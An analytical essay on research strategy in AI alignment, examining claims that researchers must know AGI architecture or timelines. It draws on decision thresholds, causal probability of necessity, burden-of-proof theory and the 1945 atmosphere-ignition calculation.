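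Doing without a fact can also be harder than finding it out. In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete when actions may have uncertain effects and nothing can be observed. This means roughly that the memory a computer needs can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. If the starting state is known and the actions are predictable, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. A solvable problem with n yes-or-no facts has a conformant plan of at most 2^(2^n) steps, which is 65,536 for four facts. Palacios and Geffner point out that even checking a conformant plan of moderate length is hard.

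These results describe worst cases and don't apply directly to alignment, but small examples show the same difficulty. Bonet and Geffner used their program to look for a fixed list of comparisons that would sort a row of numbers. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons are enough for four numbers, and twelve for six. Anyone who follows the list will sort the row without learning its original order. The program took about two minutes to find the list for six numbers, though a person who could see the numbers would have sorted them in seconds. With seven numbers, it ran out of time or memory.

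The effort is worthwhile if people will use the list many times or can't see the numbers, but it is wasted on a single row they can see. Palacios and Geffner remark that few practical problems are purely conformant, and people usually do better by combining fixed steps with observation.

### Whether researchers must know the architecture

Wentworth's hope for a general theory of agents resembles the search for a conformant plan, since he wanted an approach to alignment that would hold however an AGI learns. His model was thermodynamics. A heat engine running between a hot source at temperature H and a cold one at temperature C, both in kelvin, can turn at most 1 − C/H of the heat it absorbs into work. At 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40%, whatever the engine runs on.

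Researchers can know a limit that applies to every design without knowing a design that always works. An engineer can use thermodynamics to show that an engine can't reach 50% efficiency at certain temperatures, but not to decide where to put the valves. Engineers also built working steam engines before they had the theory. Similarly, constraints on all possible agents might rule out some safety schemes, but researchers might still have to find a separate remedy for each architecture.

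Wentworth expected more than that because he saw alignment as a problem about strong optimization in general. If he is right, it makes sense to look for a general remedy. His argument makes such a remedy plausible but doesn't show that one exists, and the sorting example suggests that finding one could be a large research project in itself.

Berg agreed that researchers need to understand strong optimization but doubted that this would be enough. He wrote in *Question 2* that the best remedy for the same danger may differ between systems. This is a good reply to the thermodynamics analogy because it distinguishes a general problem from a general solution. But it does not show that anyone needs to know the architecture, because Berg was writing about the best remedies. A remedy that is second best for every architecture might still be safe enough for all of them.

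His comparison with dogs has a similar weakness. Even if Afghan hounds do need special training, an owner can wait to see what kind of dog she has before choosing a method. She needs to know the breed in advance only if she must prepare something before the dog arrives, or if an untrained hound might do lasting damage on its first day.

AGI could be like that. Suppose a remedy takes ten years to develop, and laboratories settle on an architecture two years before the system becomes dangerous. Researchers who wait to see the architecture will finish eight years too late. To finish in time, they would have to predict the architecture, prepare for several, or find a remedy that works for all of them. I think this is a better argument for Berg's question than the one about the dogs, because it explains why researchers could not find out later. It still depends on how long remedies take and how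 much they differ between architectures, which neither man tried to estimate.

Wentworth's remark that a new architecture displaces the old one about every five years shows that predictions go out of date. This makes a remedy that doesn't rely on predictions more attractive, but it doesn't show that such a remedy exists. People may still need a fact that is hard to predict, just as a traveller without a universal adapter needs to know the shape of the sockets even if he can't find it out.

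Berg said that Wentworth had interpreted "architecture" far more narrowly than Berg intended. On the broader reading, researchers might need to know only whether a system will keep learning after its release, and the answer could stay the same through several changes of design. That question is easier to answer in advance. To show that answering it is necessary, Berg would still need a reason to think that no acceptable remedy works both for systems that keep learning and for those that don't.

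### Whether researchers must know the timeline

*Question 5* treats the timeline as a deadline, and Wentworth planned to take the shortest route to aligned AI whatever the deadline was. This plan works without a forecast if, for every possible deadline, one route is at least as likely as any other to succeed in time. But a route that is better for a distant deadline may be worse for a near one.

Suppose a thorough route takes ten years and has a 30% chance of working, while a long shot takes two years and has a 5% chance. If AGI is twenty years away, researchers should take the thorough route. If it is five years away, only the long shot could work in time. The best choice depends on the date, but researchers can choose sensibly without knowing it.

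Let p be the probability that AGI arrives before the thorough route is finished, and assume there is time for the long shot. The thorough route succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − p), and the long shot with probability 0.05. So the long shot is better only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. These figures are invented, but Wentworth's doubts about desperate measures rest on the same calculation. Researchers would have to be very confident that AGI was close before switching to the long shot made sense.

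On these figures, Wentworth still needs to know whether p is 70% or 90%, though not whether it is 20% or 70%. His view that timelines are mostly irrelevant therefore assumes that AGI is not almost certain to arrive very soon, which is itself a rough belief about timelines. Berg could fairly say that Wentworth had answered the question to that extent.

Berg accepted the multiplication. He replied that many timelines lie between having ample time and needing a desperate measure, and that the chances of success might vary across them in ways that are not obvious. The example above partly supports him. If the long shot works 15% of the time, the threshold drops from 83% to 50%, and with more routes there could be several thresholds. Wentworth answered that variation was not enough, and that Berg had to show the chances must vary so much that researchers have to address the question.

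*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that short and long timelines call for different strategies. If so, the date matters, and a strategy chosen for one date may be poor for another. Berg would also need to show that no single strategy, even one that combines several kinds of work, does well enough across the likely dates.

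A field can combine strategies more easily than one person can, since some of its members can work on long shots while others work more thoroughly. The philosopher Toby Ord recommended something similar for governments in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Ord's median date for AI able to take over the world and at least double scientific progress is 2038, though he could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months. He thought governments should hedge against early AI while building institutions and treaties that may take many years. If a treaty takes fifteen years, diplomats can't wait to learn when such AI will arrive, and they don't need to know the date to begin.

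Hedging has drawbacks, because people who work on one strategy are not available for another. The strategies may also interfere with each other. For example, a rushed campaign for emergency measures could use up goodwill that a slower treaty would have needed. The more the strategies interfere, the stronger Berg's case for estimating the timeline becomes.

Even then, researchers may not need a date. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* defended the usefulness of better estimates but agreed that people plan too much around a median year and should plan around a distribution of possible dates. Such a distribution is enough to compare the two routes above, and researchers can revise it as evidence comes in. If a distribution counts as an answer to Berg's timeline question, researchers can answer that question without knowing when AGI will arrive.

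## Claims that a question is probably necessary

Berg wrote his restated claim as P(achieving goal | failing to think about one or more of these questions) ≈ 0, where the vertical bar means "given". He used the formula to explain "probably necessary", and left firmer claims to be made in hindsight.

The words and the formula make different claims. A doctor who says an operation is probably necessary doesn't know whether the patient could recover without it. Another doctor may know that one patient in a thousand recovers without it. She is certain the operation isn't strictly necessary, but she would still say a patient who refuses it has almost no chance of recovering.

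### Four readings

Let S stand for success, A for somebody answering the question, and N for the question being strictly necessary. Somebody who calls a question "probably necessary" could mean any of these:

- Probable necessity: P(N) is high, say 80%.
- Near-necessity: P(S | no A) ≈ 0, and P(S | A) is much higher.
- Necessity for a likely success: P(S | plan) is below some threshold t for every plan without A, and at least t for some plan with A.
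- Mere relevance: P(S | A) ≠ P(S | no A).

Suppose the best plan that skips a question has a 20% chance of success, and the best plan that answers it has a 70% chance. Answering the question is not close to necessary for success, but a field that insists on better than even odds has to answer it. People might reasonably insist on such odds when failure could mean extinction. A question is relevant even if answering it only raises the chance of success from 20% to 21%. Berg's remark that the chances of success may vary with the timeline shows at most that the timeline is relevant.

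High enough confidence in strict necessity also makes success without an answer very unlikely, which is probably why people confuse the two. Suppose we are 80% confident that a question is strictly necessary. If it is, nobody succeeds without an answer. If it isn't, suppose that people who skip it have a 30% chance. Then, as long as the decision to skip the question tells us nothing about whether it is necessary:

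P(S | no A) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The probability of succeeding without an answer can't be higher than 1 − P(N), where N is the claim that an answer is strictly necessary. So 99% confidence in N limits that probability to 1%, but 80% confidence allows anything up to 20%. We also can't infer someone's confidence in N from a low probability of success without an answer. Someone who puts it at 6% might be 80% confident in N, or might be sure that a path without an answer exists but give it only a 6% chance of working.

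These two people should react differently to a counterexample. If somebody demonstrates a path that avoids the question, the person who was 80% confident can no longer think the question is strictly necessary, and her estimate of success without an answer rises from 6% to 30%. The other person already knew about the path and changes nothing. Wentworth's advice to look for ways around a question is therefore most useful to people who think the question is probably necessary.

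Berg's formula also omits the chance of success for people who do answer the question. If that chance is 40%, then a 6% chance without an answer is a strong reason to work on the question, but if it is also 6%, the answer makes no difference. A claim of strict necessity is trivially true when the goal is unattainable, and a near-zero chance of success without an answer can be just as uninformative when the goal is very hard. For example, someone who thinks AGI will almost certainly end in disaster could truthfully apply Berg's formula to any question.

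The formula covers people who neglect "one or more" of the questions, so it seems to be a claim about all five. If each question is 80% likely to be strictly necessary, independently of the others, the chance that all five are necessary is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each would have to be about 96% likely for that chance to reach 80%.

Berg could reply that the questions are not independent, because the second, third and fourth each depend on the previous answer. If those links hold on every path, the fourth question can't be necessary unless the first three are too, so the chance that all four are necessary is 80%. If the timeline question has an independent 80% chance of being necessary, the chance that all five are necessary is 64%.

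Even if almost no group that neglects any of the five questions succeeds, that would not show that each question is necessary. Suppose only the architecture question is necessary, and 99 of every 100 groups that neglect any of the five neglect that one. At most 1% of these groups would succeed, yet researchers could ignore the other four questions without harm.

### Careless groups, and the probability of necessity

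Groups that skip a question may differ in many ways from groups that answer it. Imagine 2,000 research groups, half careful and half careless. Careful groups succeed 40% of the time and careless ones 2% of the time, whether or not they answer the question. But 90% of the careful groups answer it, compared with 10% of the careless ones.

| Groups | Successes among those that answer | Successes among those that skip |
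|---|---|---|
| Careful | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| Careless | 2 of 100 | 18 of 900 |
| All | 362 of 1,000 (36%) | 58 of 1,000 (6%) |

In the bottom row, answering the question has no effect on whether a group succeeds. Groups that skip it fail more often because most of them are careless, so the row looks like strong evidence that the question is nearly necessary.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing an event from intervening to make it happen, and writes do(...) for an intervention. Here P(S | no A), the success rate of groups that chose to skip the question, is 6%. If every group were made to skip it, the success rate, P(S | do(no A)), would be 420 of 2,000, or 21%. It would also be 21% if every group were made to answer.

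The error can also go the other way. If the only groups that skip the architecture question are those whose method works on any architecture, they may do very well, but other groups would be wrong to copy them.

Berg's "≈ 0" is a judgement, since nobody has made a superhuman AGI safe and then counted the groups. But a judgement can contain the same error. Most people asked to imagine researchers who never think about the architecture of AGI will probably imagine careless ones. Wentworth, however, proposed thinking about the question, then setting it aside to work on a general theory. To estimate whether researchers need the answer, one should imagine a competent group that does this.

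Pearl also defined a probability of necessity for a single event. For a group that answered the question and succeeded, it is the chance that the group would have failed without the answer. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) is one of several works that use this probability, and in the notation used here, its formula is P(no S if we set no A | A and S).

We never see the same group both with and without an answer, so this probability is hard to determine exactly. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) explains that even a randomized experiment generally gives only a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a funder picks groups at random to receive the answer, and 40% of them succeed, compared with 6% of the rest. At most 6 of every 40 successful groups would have succeeded anyway, so the probability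 of necessity is at least 34/40, or 85%. It could be as high as 100% if the answer would have misled the 6% who succeed without it.

If both rates are 6%, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100%. The same groups might succeed either way, or the answer might help some groups succeed and cause as many others to fail. These ranges follow from bounds that Jin Tian and Pearl published in 2000, which *Causality in the Can* (2024) applies to Diet Coke and body fat.

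The bounds shrink to a single number if we assume that an answer never turns a success into a failure. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), a study of how well language models understand what they read, gives the formula for that case:

Probability of necessity = [P(S) − P(S | do(no A))] / P(A and S)

For the 2,000 groups, this is (0.21 − 0.21) / 0.181, which is zero, so none of the 362 groups that answered the question and succeeded needed the answer. In the funder's experiment, the same assumption gives 85%.

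An answer can be necessary in this sense without being close to sufficient. Under the same assumption, only 34 of every 94 groups (about 36%) that failed without the answer would have succeeded with it. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) points out that the probability of being both necessary and sufficient can't exceed the probability of either one, so a low probability of being both doesn't rule out a high probability of being necessary. This is consistent with Berg's position, since he never claimed that answering his questions would be sufficient.

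The probability of necessity applies only after a success. Even then, an observer has to estimate what would have happened without the answer, so the measure would not give Berg the certainty he expected from hindsight. It also describes particular successes, whereas strict necessity covers every path to success. In the experiment, at least 85% of the groups that succeeded with an answer needed it, but 6% of the groups without one also succeeded.

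### "Almost always necessary" in social science

Social scientists who look for necessary conditions must decide how to treat exceptions. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, notes that real data often violate strict relations of necessity and sufficiency because they contain noise. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which looks mainly for sufficient combinations of conditions but can also test for necessary ones. In *Fuzzy-Set Social Science* (2000), he suggested 80% as a benchmark for calling a condition "almost always" necessary, measured as the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition.

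That share is P(A | S), whereas Berg's formula is about P(S | no A). If every success includes an answer, nobody succeeds without one, so the two measures agree. With exceptions, they can support different conclusions. Suppose 200 groups answer a question and 80 of them succeed, while 40 groups skip it and 20 of them succeed. Of the 100 successes, 80 had an answer, which reaches Ragin's benchmark. Yet 50% of the groups that skipped the question succeeded, compared with 40% of those that answered it.

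Jan Dul, a management researcher in Rotterdam, designed a method specifically for finding necessary conditions. It plots each case by its level of the condition and its level of the outcome. If the condition is necessary, no case combines a low level of the condition with a high level of the outcome, so that corner of the plot stays empty. Dul (2026), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, distinguishes three views of what "necessary" means here:

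- On the deterministic view, the outcome never occurs without the condition.
- On the probabilistic view, the outcome probably doesn't occur without the condition, and the corner is only emptier than the rest of the plot. Dul places Pearl's probability of necessity here.
- On the typicality view, which he borrows from physics, the outcome almost never occurs without the condition, but nobody attaches a probability to the exceptions.

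Dul's method uses the deterministic and typicality views. He writes that a genuine case in the empty corner is evidence against necessity, not evidence that necessity holds "with high probability". A researcher may correct or remove a case that results from a measurement error. A few genuine exceptions may stay as special cases, but if there are many, the researcher should reject or redefine the claim.

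Dul does not say how many exceptions are too many, so one counterexample can't settle a typicality claim. He suggests studying an exception closely, because it may be an innovative case. In a research field, the exception may be the most valuable case, because a group that succeeded without answering a supposedly necessary question has found a new approach.

One can also deal with exceptions by narrowing the claim. *Theory*, a chapter of an earlier online version of Dul's book, discusses the claim that understanding English is necessary for reading that book. Someone reading a translation is an exception, so the chapter restricts the claim to readers of the original. Berg could similarly say that predicting the architecture is necessary for researchers who design a separate remedy for each architecture. That claim is much easier to defend, but it gives Wentworth no reason to make the prediction.

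The method can also handle degrees. Vis and Dul ask, for example, what level of intelligence a person needs for a given level of job performance. We can similarly ask how much researchers need to know for a given chance of success. A rough idea of an AGI's architecture might be enough for a 20% chance of making it safe, while a 70% chance might require a detailed one. Someone who says only that researchers "must know the architecture" hasn't specified how much they must know or for what chance of success.

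Critics doubt that an empty corner shows necessity. A 2026 paper reported necessity effects of feeling like a burden and of not belonging on suicidal ideation. *Questionable necessity effects on suicidal ideation* argues that a correlation could produce the same pattern, and that some third factor could produce the correlation. *Questionable necessity effects of positive affect on life satisfaction* similarly finds that correlations between the variables could account for the effects reported in another 2026 paper.

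Among the 2,000 groups, for example, 5.8% of those that skip the question succeed. If a researcher draws ten of the groups that skip it at random, there is about a 55% chance that none of them succeeded. She might then conclude that the answer is necessary, though it has no effect on success. With 100 such groups, the chance that none succeeded falls to about 0.3%.

Large samples cause the opposite difficulty. In *Must-have, or maybe not?*, Richter, Ringle and Sarstedt (2026) worry that extreme responses become more likely as samples grow and can hide a real necessary condition. They propose a way to test how much the results depend on such responses. Researchers must then use what they know about a stray case to judge whether it is a mistake or a real exception.

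In reply to earlier critics, Dul, van der Laan and colleagues argued that the method's significance test guards against mistaking chance for an effect, but they agreed that no such test can establish the research hypothesis itself. Their defence is fair, though a claim of necessity still needs an explanation of why nothing else could replace the condition.

### Wentworth's two standards

Wentworth also used two standards for necessity. He first proposed that a question is unnecessary "if it's possible" to succeed without answering it. Later in the thread, he asked how Berg could be so sure that a narrower study would yield information without which there is "no realistic hope" of solving the problem. A remote possibility of succeeding without the answer would refute a claim of necessity under the first standard but not under the second.

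Berg agreed to the "possible" test and immediately offered his formula, which doesn't meet it. A chance of about zero is still a chance, and it may come from a path on which nobody answers the question. Wentworth could have won the argument on this technicality, but he argued instead that Berg had not justified his confidence, which is a good objection under either standard.

"If it's possible" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that there is a path that doesn't require an answer, in which case the question is not strictly necessary. Or it could mean only that there might be such a path, for all anybody knows. Then the question could still be necessary, but nobody has shown that it is, and what Berg must show depends on who has the burden of proof.

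The "no realistic hope" standard is easier to defend, because under the other standard a fluke is enough to refute almost any claim. Wentworth allowed for flukes in his own theory. He wanted constraints that apply to all agents, "or at least" all those that work with more than an exponentially tiny probability, and he qualified the laws of heat engines in the same way. If we can make an exception for extremely unlikely events when stating a law of thermodynamics, we can also make one when claiming that a research question is necessary.

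"Realistic" is still vague without a number and a comparison. A 6% chance of success without an answer may seem unrealistic to someone who expects 40% with one, but it would be worth pursuing if the best alternative offered 7%. Wentworth also wrote of what it takes to "robustly achieve a good outcome", which suggests a higher standard, since a path with a 6% chance offers some hope but isn't robust. A question might therefore be unnecessary for a realistic hope of success but necessary for the kind of success both men wanted.

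### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, so Trump's chance of passing all six was at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures would have given him at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two.

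Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. The article *multiple stage fallacy* describes what goes wrong. Forecasters should estimate each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, but they find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. Some stages may also be optional, as when Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention.

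Treating an optional stage as required is the same mistake as calling an unnecessary question necessary. Suppose a pessimist gives researchers a 60% chance of answering each of Berg's questions correctly and treats the questions as independent. The chance of getting every required answer is about 8% if success requires all five, but 36% if it requires only two. Berg didn't make this calculation, but anyone who accepts his original wording could easily make it.

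Yudkowsky advised against ever reasoning this way. Some commenters replied that the mathematics is correct, since the probability of several things all happening is the product of their conditional probabilities. One commenter imagines a jar of jelly beans that is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is one third. Multiplying together 100 factors of one third gives the wrong answer only because it ignores that once the first bean is blue, the rest must be too.

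The fallacy is also not always the main reason estimates differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI into premises and estimated it at 5%. Nate Soares of MIRI estimated it at 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares thought his number was probably a bit low, partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three of the conditions he had multiplied. But he took the size of the gap as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagreed substantially about AI itself.

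*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticizes a blogger for reaching a low estimate of risk by multiplying probabilities across five stages. It notes that five stages at 90% each give 59%, while five at 80% give about 33%. The 33% chance that all five of Berg's questions are necessary is calculated the same way and deserves the same suspicion. Someone who learned that four were necessary should probably become more confident about the fifth, and 80% may just be a number that sounds reasonable.

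People who deny that a question is necessary can make the reverse mistake. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely. Suppose a critic lists ten ways to make AGI safe without knowing its architecture and gives each a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89%. But if all ten require a remedy that suits every architecture, and there is a 20% chance that such a remedy exists, then the chance that any of them works is at most 20%, however many more such ways the critic adds.

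## Who has to prove what

The thread between Berg and Wentworth ended with neither a proof that the five questions were necessary nor a complete plan that avoided them. The right conclusion depends on who had the burden of proof, the duty to support a claim. If Berg had it, readers should not yet accept that the questions are necessary. If Wentworth had it, they should treat the questions as necessary until somebody finds a way around them.

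### Courts, conversations and degrees of belief

The American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer pointed out in *The Burden of Proof* (1890) that lawyers used "burden of proof" for two different duties. One is to produce enough evidence for a court to consider a point, and the other is to persuade the court of that point by the end of the trial. These duties can fall on different parties. In England, for example, a defendant who says she acted in self-defence has to point to some evidence that she did. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did not.

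Wentworth thought he was in roughly the defendant's position. In his view, Berg had to persuade readers that no route to safe AGI avoids the questions, while he only had to point to something that looked like such a route. He pointed to most of the strategies in MIRI's cluster, and Berg asked for a specific one. So they disagreed partly about whether Wentworth had offered enough to require an answer from Berg.

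Conversations have no judge to assign the burden of proof. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Burden of Proof* (1988) and later work, derived it from the kind of conversation and the position each person takes in it. When one person defends a thesis and the other only doubts it, only the first has something to prove, but both do if they defend contradictory theses. Smaller burdens also pass back and forth as people make new assertions.

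Wentworth claimed outright that none of the five questions needed an answer, but when Berg challenged him, he put the burden of proof on Berg. That would be fair if Wentworth had only doubted Berg's thesis, but he had claimed the opposite. It is an argument from ignorance to conclude that the questions are unnecessary because nobody has proved them necessary, or that they are necessary because nobody has a complete alternative.

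The cognitive psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford questioned whether the legal burden of proof fits ordinary arguments. In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), they pointed out that a court must reach a decision, so it needs a threshold of belief at which to convict. People who argue about an idea often just become more or less confident in it. A reader of the thread could go from 50% to 30% confidence that the architecture question is necessary without deciding which side is right.

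A threshold matters once somebody has to act on the claim, and the costs of the two possible mistakes determine where it should be. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, a the cost of acting on it if it is false, and b the cost of not acting on it if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and not acting has an expected cost of p × b. So it is better to act when:

p > a / (a + b)

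John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt.

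The amount of evidence needed to reach the threshold depends on how confident people were initially. The table below compares readers who start out 20% and 80% confident in a claim. "4 times" means the evidence is four times as likely to turn up if that side is right as if it is wrong.

| Cost of wrongly acting, compared with wrongly not acting | Confidence needed to act | Starting at 20% | Starting at 80% |
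|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 91% | Claimant needs 40 times | Claimant needs 2.5 times |
| The same | 50% | Claimant needs 4 times | Doubter needs 4 times |
| One tenth as high | 9% | Doubter needs 2.5 times | Doubter needs 40 times |

Two people can therefore disagree about who has the burden of proof because they started with different beliefs, even if they agree about the stakes. Berg had found his questions in every approach he knew, so he probably thought that anyone who denied their importance had to explain why. Wentworth already had a research plan that didn't use them.

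### Wentworth's argument, step by step

We can set out Wentworth's case against Berg in five steps:

1. Whoever says that a field must answer a question is making a claim about every path to the goal.
2. One path that avoids the question makes the claim false.
3. So Berg can't just show that the answer might be crucial. He has to show that nobody can manage without it.
4. Berg made the claim, so he has to support it.
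5. Until he does, Wentworth can reject the claim without knowing whether the answer will turn out to matter.

The first two steps follow from the definition of strict necessity. The second doesn't hold for near-necessity, which allows paths with a tiny chance of success, but the third needs only a slight change. After Berg restated his claim as one about probability, he still had to show that every path without an answer is very unlikely to work.

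As long as nobody knows whether the architecture matters, "it might matter" and "it might not matter" can both be true. Berg asked how Wentworth could be so sure that a narrower study would add only noise. Even if Wentworth had admitted that he wasn't sure, Berg would have been no closer to showing that the study was necessary.

Berg's comparison with dogs shows how easy it is to slide from "might" to "must". If he is right that Afghan hounds need something extra, that suggests AGIs might need separate methods too. But to conclude that researchers must know the architecture, Berg also has to show that AGIs do differ in this way and that no single method suits them all. If hounds only need more of the same training, as Wentworth guessed, an owner who doesn't know her dog's breed can train it as though it were a hound.

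Neither man had looked closely into hounds. Berg wrote that they were "apparently" harder to train, and Wentworth said he had read nothing about it. The analogy is still a reasonable objection to Wentworth's assertion, in his first comment, that the details of an architecture are effectively noise. A breed that needs its own training methods is a reason to doubt such a sweeping statement. The analogy makes Wentworth's thesis less certain but does little to establish Berg's.

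Berg had a partial answer to the fourth step. He said that the post was little more than an introduction and that he would defend each question in its own post. Wentworth was therefore criticizing him for leaving out arguments he had not yet published. But a promise of evidence doesn't shift the burden of proof, and until the later posts appeared, readers had no reason to accept the claim at full strength.

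The fifth step is right if "reject" means declining to accept the claim, but wrong if it means concluding that the question is unnecessary.

### How good a counterexample has to be

Wentworth declined Berg's request for a complete agenda that avoids the questions. He added that noticing that a question may be unnecessary is much easier than working out a whole plan, and Berg agreed.

Berg asked for too much. He had no complete plan that answered the questions either. If only a complete plan could refute a claim of necessity, critics would have to solve the field's whole problem first, and by then nobody would need advice about which questions to work on.

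A partial plan may leave out the part where the question comes up. Wentworth wanted a strategy that rules out whole classes of failure without anyone first listing the likely ones. Berg asked how people could, even in theory, avoid dangers they know nothing about, and argued that a danger is no longer completely unknown once they can describe a strategy for dealing with it.

Wentworth's idea makes sense, as a fence around a chicken run shows. The fence keeps out foxes, stray dogs and animals the farmer has never heard of, so she can build it without a list of predators. But a hawk can still get in. To be sure the fence is enough, she has to know that no flying predator will attack her chickens, which is part of the question she hoped to skip.

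In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Imre Lakatos distinguished counterexamples to a mathematical conjecture from counterexamples to one step in its proof. If a step fails, the conjecture may still be true, but that proof no longer supports it. The fence is a counterexample to the step from "she must keep predators out" to "she must list the predators", even though it doesn't make the chickens safe. The theory of agents that Wentworth hopes for would also refute the step from "researchers must control an AGI" to "researchers must predict how it will learn". A plausible partial route is enough to show that Berg's argument has a gap, but somebody has to work out more of the route to show that the question is unnecessary.

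It is harder to say how likely the route must be to work, since a bare possibility of success shouldn't count. Fred Dretske discussed a similar problem about knowledge in *Epistemic Operators* (1970). A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". The zoo might have put painted mules there instead, but she would not normally have to check unless, for example, a keeper told her that the zebras were ill and that he had spent the morning painting mules.

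Likewise, someone who claims that a question is necessary shouldn't have to rule out every way researchers might succeed by luck without answering it. She must address a proposed route around the question if its supporters can say what researchers would do where the question was supposed to arise, and give some reason to expect that to work. Wentworth arguably met this standard for architecture by proposing a general theory and giving a reason to expect one. His remark about MIRI's strategies did not meet it, because he did not say which strategy avoids which question.

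### What the doubter owes

Doubters may also rely on unproved claims. The reader who sided with Berg attributed to Wentworth the view that alignment first needs a scientific revolution. The reader called it a speculative assumption, popular at MIRI and on the forum, and just another paradigm, and preferred to explore and combine existing paradigms from other disciplines.

If Wentworth held this assumption, he too had a claim of necessity to defend, arguably a bolder one than Berg's. He would have to show that no combination of existing ideas leads to safe AGI. But his criticism of Berg's reasoning doesn't depend on the assumption, since "might" doesn't imply "must" whether or not one expects a revolution.

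Wentworth made a similar claim in passing when he wrote that a strategy that works for any architecture seems plausible, "or arguably even necessary". By his own standard, he would have to show that no strategy designed for a particular architecture could work.

The following table sets out what people owe for different claims about a question.

| Claim | What the person making it has to show |
|---|---|
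| The field must answer it | Every realistic path needs an answer |
| Nobody has shown that the field must answer it | A gap in the argument, or a serious candidate for a way around the question |
| The field does not need to answer it | A route that avoids the question and has a realistic chance of working |
| Working on it does harm | The harm, and that researchers would otherwise do something better |

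Wentworth made every claim in the table except the first, and his support for the second is the strongest. His reasons for thinking that the architecture question does harm suggest that it wastes effort, which matters in a small field. But he would also have to show that outdated work leaves little of use behind and that his own kind of theory is a better use of the time, because wrongly talking researchers out of a question may do as much damage as wrongly insisting on it.

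### Choosing one's own work and directing a field's money

How much support the claim needs depends on what people will do with it. A researcher who uses it only to choose her own next project risks perhaps a year of her time. She needs to believe that the question is more promising than her other ideas, but not that it is necessary.

Even here, a false belief in necessity causes delay. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, describes procrastinating because of what he calls a fake prerequisite. He put off answering an email about his plans after graduation because answering seemed to require working out his whole future first. Researchers can get stuck in the same way if they believe they must predict the architecture of AGI before starting on anything else. They can easily test the belief by starting anyway and seeing whether they need the prediction.

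Berg intended his sequence for both new and seasoned researchers, so he was trying to guide other people's work as well as follow his own interests. A newcomer who believed that success was impossible without answers to the five questions might drop a promising project that addressed none of them. If the claim is wrong and many people act on it, they all make the same mistake.

A funder can reduce that risk by acting on the claim only in part. If she can pay for ten projects, she can give one to the architecture question just because she thinks it is promising. She would need a stronger reason to give it all ten, namely that the tenth architecture project will do more good than the best project of any other kind. Even proof that the question is necessary would not establish that, because the field might need several of the other projects too.

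### Blocking an action: the atmosphere in 1945

People can also use a claim of necessity to stop something, by insisting that it not go ahead until a question has been answered. In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might be hot enough to make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If the energy released by fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen, and physicists on the project kept checking before the first bomb test in July 1945.

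The best-known written account, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. The three physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. They had no satisfactory measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. They did not need the true rate to rule out ignition, because air that could not ignite at the assumed rate could not ignite at a lower one.

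They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Above a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but the bombs then under consideration could not heat nearly enough air to that temperature, and a further process would increase the losses. They still wrote that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

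Answering a question can be necessary to justify an action even if the action would turn out well without an answer. Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It could not, so in the strict sense nobody had to answer his question for the world to survive. But the physicists could not responsibly have tested the bomb without answering it, because they knew of a specific mechanism by which the test might have killed everyone.

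The threshold formula explains why the burden was on the people who wanted to explode the bomb. If wrongly going ahead is far worse than wrongly waiting, a small probability of disaster is enough to justify waiting. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to an expected 6,900 deaths, so even this limit was not obviously strict enough.

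Somebody who blocks an action on these grounds may still think the action is probably safe. With the figures in the last row of the earlier table, for example, 10% confidence that training a system is dangerous is enough to justify a delay. But that 10% doesn't make it likely that the field must answer any particular question, and someone who supports the delay should not claim that it does.

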